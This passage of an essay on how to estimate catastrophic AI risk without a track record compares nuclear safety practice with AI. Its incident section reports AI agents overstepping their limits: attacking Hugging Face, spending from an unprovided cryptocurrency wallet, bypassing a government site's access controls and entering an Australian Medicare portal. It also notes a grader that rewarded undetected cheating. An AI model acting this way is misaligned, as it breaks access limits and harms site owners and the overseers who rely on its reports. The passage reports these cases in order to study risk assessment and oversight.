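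Stating beliefs as numbers can also show that they are inconsistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction through AI at 1 in a million and the chance of a cyberattack in which AI helps shut down a national power grid at 1 per cent, and says that such an attack would raise the extinction estimate to 1 in 1,000. These beliefs conflict, because 1 per cent of 1 in 1,000 is 1 in 100,000, which is already ten times the sceptic's overall estimate. The sceptic has to change at least one of them, even though none rests on a measured rate.

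In a comment below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader raised a different objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small, or that restricting AI would make things worse, as the essay maintains. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of possible risks and help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The essay itself makes judgements about the size of the risk. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with an estimate of 15 per cent, Narayanan and Kapoor remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which puts their threshold for optimism near 1 in 7,000.

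Their argument is a good reason not to treat a survey median as a measurement, but it doesn't support treating the risk as zero.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A risk analysis gives the chance of a disaster on the assumption that the analysis itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the chance that it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

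P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report's estimate of the chance of disaster assumes the report is sound, so the total chance must also include the chance of disaster if the report is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the total is just over 1 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility that the report is flawed.

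Such mistakes are common enough to matter. In 1999 physicists estimated that a particle collider in New York State had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Ord and colleagues point out that the argument had about 30 steps, and that an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so a flaw in the analysis does not necessarily mean that the machine is dangerous. The same gap weakens any estimate based on humanity's survival so far.

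Suppose a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment puts the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the assessment is seriously flawed, in which case the rate is 1 in 1,000. The combined estimate is 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.0000975, or about 1 in 10,000, so the possibility of a flaw nearly doubles the estimate. The 5 per cent is invented, but the 1 in 1,000 is close to the rate at which commercial reactors melted down before 1990.

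The table applies the formula to other cases. The AI rows show the total chance of catastrophe over some stated period. They are for a hypothetical developer who has argued that the risk is 1 in a million, with an even chance that the argument is flawed. They use the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range as the risk if the argument is flawed.

| Case | Analysis gives | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Result | Share due to a possible flaw |
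|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reactor | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 51% |
| Reactor with a very low claim | 1 in 10 million | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 99.8% |
| AI, low end | 1 in a million | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 99% |
| AI, high end | 1 in a million | 50% | 1 in 6 | 1 in 12 | over 99.9% |

If the reactor maker improved its calculated figure from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10 million, the overall estimate would only halve. For AI, the developer's figure makes almost no difference, since replacing 1 in a million with 1 in a billion would leave the high-end result at 1 in 12. The result depends mainly on how likely the safety argument is to fail and how dangerous the system would be if it did. Engineers can roughly estimate that danger from reactors that had accidents, but for AI it is the same unknown that forecasters were already arguing about.

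Ord and colleagues argue that the possibility of a mistake should raise an extremely low risk estimate, even though the mistake could be in either direction, because almost any other figure is higher. The same possibility should lower an estimate near certainty. Someone who calculates a 99 per cent chance of extinction, but allows a 30 per cent chance that the reasoning is wrong and a 5 per cent risk if it is, should put the risk at 71 per cent.

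### A wide range and a high average

Being unsure of a probability is different from thinking it high. Each row below describes a person who considers three values equally likely.

| Values considered | Highest divided by lowest | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 1%, 2% | 4 | 1% | 1.2% |
| 0.01%, 1%, 50% | 5,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 0.000001%, 0.0001%, 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0001% | 0.003% |
| 1%, 90%, 95% | 95 | 90% | 62% |

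The average is the overall chance the person gives the event, calculated in the same way as in the formula for flawed analyses. The second row has a high average because its range reaches 50 per cent and the person takes that value seriously. If the person gave the 50 per cent value only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, it would add 0.05 percentage points to the average. The third row has an even wider range but a tiny average.

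Ignorance raises an estimate of catastrophic risk only if high values are plausible, and a missing track record alone doesn't make them plausible. As Ord and colleagues observe, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But nobody has a mechanism by which it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it. AI researchers do propose mechanisms for catastrophe, so the estimate depends on how much weight those mechanisms deserve.

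Experts may also disagree partly because some report a median and others an average. Narayanan and Kapoor note that common scoring rules reward forecasters for reporting the average of their range, though the median may be closer to what people think of as their belief. Two people who both hold the views in the second row could honestly answer 1 per cent and 17 per cent. Similarly, Freitas-Groff's figure for newly arrived species is 6.7 per cent as an arithmetic mean and 0.52 per cent as a geometric mean. The Lewis group objected to the same kind of choice in the Reactor Safety Study.

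In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, and that this is partly why he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

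Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1 per cent risk would seem to justify drastic measures, so a poorly founded number can end up deciding policy. The extreme version of this problem is called Pascal's mugging, in which a large enough threat outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. This answers the objection about tiny probabilities, but not the complaint that the numbers lack a basis. Gowers's calculation also needs an estimate of what the research would achieve, which nobody has measured either. Spending some mathematicians' time on a guess of 0.1 points does little harm if the guess is wrong, whereas halting AI development on equally thin evidence could do a great deal of harm.

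## What could stand in for a track record?

A track record takes years to build, but companies replace their frontier models within months. Regulators, insurers and developers therefore look for other evidence, and much of what they have tried comes from industries that once had short track records themselves.

### Shared reports of near-accidents

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, about nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The warnings from Davis-Besse had never reached Three Mile Island's operators, and the utilities wanted a system that would pass on future warnings.

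INPO's *Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network (SEE-IN) Program Description* (1982) describes how this worked. Plants mailed their event reports to INPO and the NRC at the same time. An experienced reviewer checked each report against a list of warning signs, such as several failures at once or a common cause, and marked the event significant, possibly significant or not significant. If the first reviewer dismissed a report, a second read it independently, and INPO closed the file only if both agreed. INPO estimated that 3 to 4 per cent of events reached a fuller analysis, in which engineers looked for the underlying problem and worked out what other plants should do about it. INPO sent any recommendations to the utilities, which decided how to apply them and reported back.

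INPO also looked for events that were minor individually but kept recurring. The nine relief valves that stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island would have been a clear example.

INPO describes its present work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. Every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. Teams that include staff from other plants inspect each plant, and their findings affect what its owner pays for insurance. INPO keeps the findings confidential so that staff will speak frankly. Utilities accept this arrangement because they recognise that what one of them does affects all the others.

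Lochbaum (2016), a nuclear engineer then writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in *Nuclear (Information) Power* that INPO guarded its reports very closely. He also found that very few reports of operating experience described a new problem, because plants had already learned most of the lessons and let them lapse. INPO acknowledges that the industry is struggling to halve the number of consequential events from its 2021 level.

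Near-accidents show which failures occur and how they combine. To estimate the chance of a core melt from them, analysts at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also need to know which safeguards remained and how often those fail. AI developers could copy the reporting system run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, but they don't have figures for how often their own safeguards fail.

### AI incident reports

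OpenAI set up a public page of incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The page listed 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, for example, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish a task. OpenAI found out in September.

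In another case, a model got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second AI model graded the work and marked some of the responses correct. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, has argued that this kind of grading may have led to the Hugging Face attack, since a model that earns credit for undetected cheating becomes more likely to cheat again.

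OpenAI's reports have some of the practical value of INPO's. They describe how each failure happened, and the company responded by blocking models from the live internet during training and testing and by monitoring more of their activity. But to estimate a failure rate, an analyst would also need to know how many tasks the agents attempted and what share of misbehaviour the monitoring catches. The cluster of reported failures in May and June is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have behaved unusually badly then, or OpenAI may have searched those months most thoroughly after the July attack.

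One of the June incidents became a diplomatic problem. On 18 June an OpenAI model entered a restricted statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The company told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

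OpenAI didn't notice the breach until mid-August, about two months into that delay, and then spent roughly four more weeks investigating. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on *The Guardian*'s reporting, recounts that the company then sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that runs the portal first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. INPO had dealt with this problem by 1982, when it kept the names and phone numbers of designated contacts at every nuclear utility.

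American states have begun to require faster reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both periods start when the company learns of the incident, so neither law would have shortened the two months in which OpenAI did not know what had happened.

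California's SB 53 also defines critical incidents narrowly. They must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The law defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single event that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that enters a foreign government's portal and hurts nobody probably wouldn't qualify, even though the nuclear industry's most useful warning, the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, hurt nobody either.

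Companies have reasons to keep quiet about small incidents, including lawsuits and embarrassment. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop favoured legal protection for companies that disclose risks in good faith, and a neutral body to collect the reports. The experts cited NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others who might be reluctant to go directly to the aviation regulator.

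### Structured estimates

Several groups have tried to develop the risk calculation that AI lacks. PRA for AI, by Wisakanto and colleagues, is the closest to nuclear practice. It keeps the structure of a probabilistic risk assessment but relies largely on judgement for its inputs.

Assessors start with a long classification of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and of the parts of society it could affect. They take one item at a time, assume it is at the highest level plausible for that system while everything else stays fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence as well as from error, since a system that plans well but ignores side effects can be worse than one that plans badly. Then they trace each route from the system to the harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of each step, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

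The estimates are bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, because nobody could defend a more exact figure. Suppose a disaster requires three steps. Assessors put the probability of the first between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the second, given the first, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the third, given the first two, between 1 in 10 and certain. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in a million, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 1,000. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 100,000 could not tell from this range whether the system was acceptable. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and accept less precision in return for breadth.

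Scenario-based models are narrower and more detailed. In the method of Murray and colleagues (2025), which Jackson and colleagues review, analysts choose a type of attack and use past cases to estimate how often it happens, how often it succeeds and how much damage it does. Experts then use an AI model's scores on relevant tests to estimate a range for how much its help would change each figure. A computer samples from these ranges many times, as in a nuclear PRA, to produce a range for the yearly damage. The method suits cybercrime because past cases provide the starting figures, but for a permanent loss of human control, experts have no past rate to adjust.

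A Bayesian network addresses a different weakness, the habit of treating related steps as independent. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being a strong hacker. A strong hacker succeeds at each of two steps of an attack half the time, and a weak one never does. Each step therefore has a 10 per cent chance of success, and multiplying the two gives a 1 per cent chance that both succeed. The network includes the model's hacking ability as a shared cause of both steps, so it gives 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 per cent.

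The tables grow quickly, however. A variable that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs 1,024 rows, and someone has to supply the number for each. The standard form also cannot represent loops, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other.

Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but Jackson and colleagues observe that a model of AI catastrophe has no comparable records, and that waiting for the outcomes would defeat its purpose. They suggest partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones the result depends on. They can also test a single step by experiment. For instance, they could give an AI model to some novice hackers but not others, then compare the difference between the groups' results with what the experts predicted.

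Such a trial might show that one figure is ten times too high, but not that the list of scenarios is complete. Several workshop participants thought that many current models are best read as lower limits on the risk. Nuclear analysts can't prove completeness either, but they can compare a large share of their inputs with operating data. Some AI risk modellers have instead used language models to simulate the experts, which means asking one AI system to estimate the danger of another built in much the same way.

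The models may be more useful for comparing precautions than for measuring risk. Two models' estimates of yearly damage could differ by a factor of 100, and both could still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. Results from the European teams that studied the same ammonia plant showed a similar pattern.

### Safety cases and outside reviewers

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might argue that a model cannot escape the developer's control because it lacks certain abilities, monitoring would catch an attempt, and testing would have revealed if either claim were false. Each of these claims needs its own support. Unlike a list of test scores, a safety case lets regulators see what the conclusion depends on.

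It is also the method's weakness, because one false claim can invalidate the whole argument. If a case rests on 20 independent claims, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 36 per cent. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a developer looking for an argument it can complete may define the system's use too narrowly and leave out the dangerous situations. Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases do not aim to list every route to harm or estimate how likely each one is, so they cannot replace a risk model.

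AI companies publish risk reports that make related arguments in looser form, and outsiders have started to check them. In November 2026 METR, which had seen internal data, reviewed Anthropic's August report and said the report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of this speedup came from AI helping with the research.

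The disagreement matters because the faster a company's models improve, the sooner its evidence about the current one goes out of date. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Readers can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

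In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to give outside reviewers longer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, including METR, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays to publication.

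These reviewers can check whether a company's public account matches its internal evidence, and they may find incidents the company missed. INPO's inspectors do much the same at power plants, but they cover every American operator, so failing plants are inspected too. AI evaluators work only where companies have invited them, although they publish their findings and INPO doesn't. A reviewer can't learn from either kind of access how to calculate the chance of a catastrophe if the developer doesn't know how.

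### When an old judgement covers a new model

Evidence about one AI model would be worth more if some of it carried over to the next. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, contains a test for this. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an older one, with regard to a particular risk, if

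- it foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk;
- it knows of no difference in the model's design, behaviour, access to tools or safeguards that would be likely to raise the risk.

A model that passes can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise expects for that risk. The older model must either have been through the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code came out. In either case, the company must have enough information about the older model and no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If the older model qualifies because it predates the code, the argument is close to one from a track record, since people have used the model and no such grounds have emerged.

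The test resembles the "proven in use" rule for industrial components, but it is easier to pass because the European code relies on benchmarks and what the company knows instead of a long failure-free record. That is reasonable for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It would be less reliable for a model like the one Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code, whose behaviour changed in areas the training did not cover. A benchmark of dangerous abilities might have shown no increase, and few people would have listed the training as a reason for concern before the experiment.

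A new frontier model will usually fail the test because it scores higher than its predecessors, so the rule doesn't help with the models for which there is the least evidence. Excluding these models seems right, since the failures people fear most may depend on abilities that no earlier model had.

### Proof

A mathematical proof doesn't depend on an operating record, because it covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. Wisakanto and colleagues think the most dependable quantitative assurances about advanced AI will have to be provable.

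AI has greatly reduced the work needed to prove properties of ordinary software. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. For comparison, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* cites the earlier verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs, for a library for a type of computer chip, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

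The narrow wording of that result is typical. A proof shows only that a program meets an exact statement of what it must or must not do, so a library proved free of memory errors can still send a file to the wrong person.

Researchers have proved statements about small neural networks too. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues studied networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had 300 artificial neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for instance, that a network would always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. The researchers could write down the dangerous situations as ranges of numbers because the inputs were physical measurements.

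Nobody can do this for a frontier model's most important behaviour. The input can be any text or image, the network is many millions of times larger, and "does not help to cause a catastrophe" has no mathematical definition. The 123 proofs are about the libraries and are not evidence of how Claude itself would behave.

Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that each combines firm guarantees against the worst events with probabilities for the rest. They say AI lacks such guarantees because developers train models instead of designing them, and they call for research into verifiable systems.

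In the meantime, engineers could use proofs to strengthen the barriers around a model. If they proved that a filter passes only commands on an approved list, they could rely on the filter without predicting what the model will do. Nuclear regulators suggest a similar approach, in which simple conventional equipment surrounds the AI. This works best when the approved list is short. A model that gives advice, or writes programs for other people to run, can do harm through output that the filter is supposed to allow.

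### Insurance without loss data

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate risks correctly, but their prices may be a poor substitute for expert opinion about catastrophe, because they reflect only the losses insurers agree to cover. In the 1950s, American insurers had no record of losses from nuclear power plants. They formed pools and offered $60 million of cover for each reactor, less than 1% of the $7 billion in property damage that the Atomic Energy Commission's 1957 study estimated for the worst accident it considered.

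Insurers would cover $60 million of the liability for a reactor accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress had the government cover a further $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million, 8 per cent of the worst-case loss. Nobody had to agree on the probability of an accident, because the insurers knew the most they could lose and the public carried the rest. The $60 million reflected how much the insurers could afford to pay, so it was poor evidence about the safety of reactors.

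Congress later moved most of the government's share to the industry. If an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers, the owners of all the other reactors must now contribute too, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, for a total of about $16 billion. Each utility could therefore lose money if a competitor has an accident, which gives it another reason to want strict inspections from INPO.

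Insurers of AI have partly repeated the caution of the 1950s. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* article *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from business policies. An executive at the broker Aon told the paper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault in a widely used model that produced thousands of claims at once. Such a fault would be another common-cause failure. Insurers depend on their customers' losses being mostly independent, just as redundant pumps protect a plant only if they are unlikely to fail together.

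Since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have sold cover for a more modest AI risk, paying out when a customer's AI tool performs worse than it did at the start. They can price this risk because someone has measured the tool's initial error rate. Nobody has a comparable rate for an AI catastrophe. There is also no equivalent of the $7 billion estimate, so legislators who wanted a Price-Anderson Act for AI would have to decide how much of the loss to cover without knowing how large it could be. Insurance could not compensate anyone for human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.
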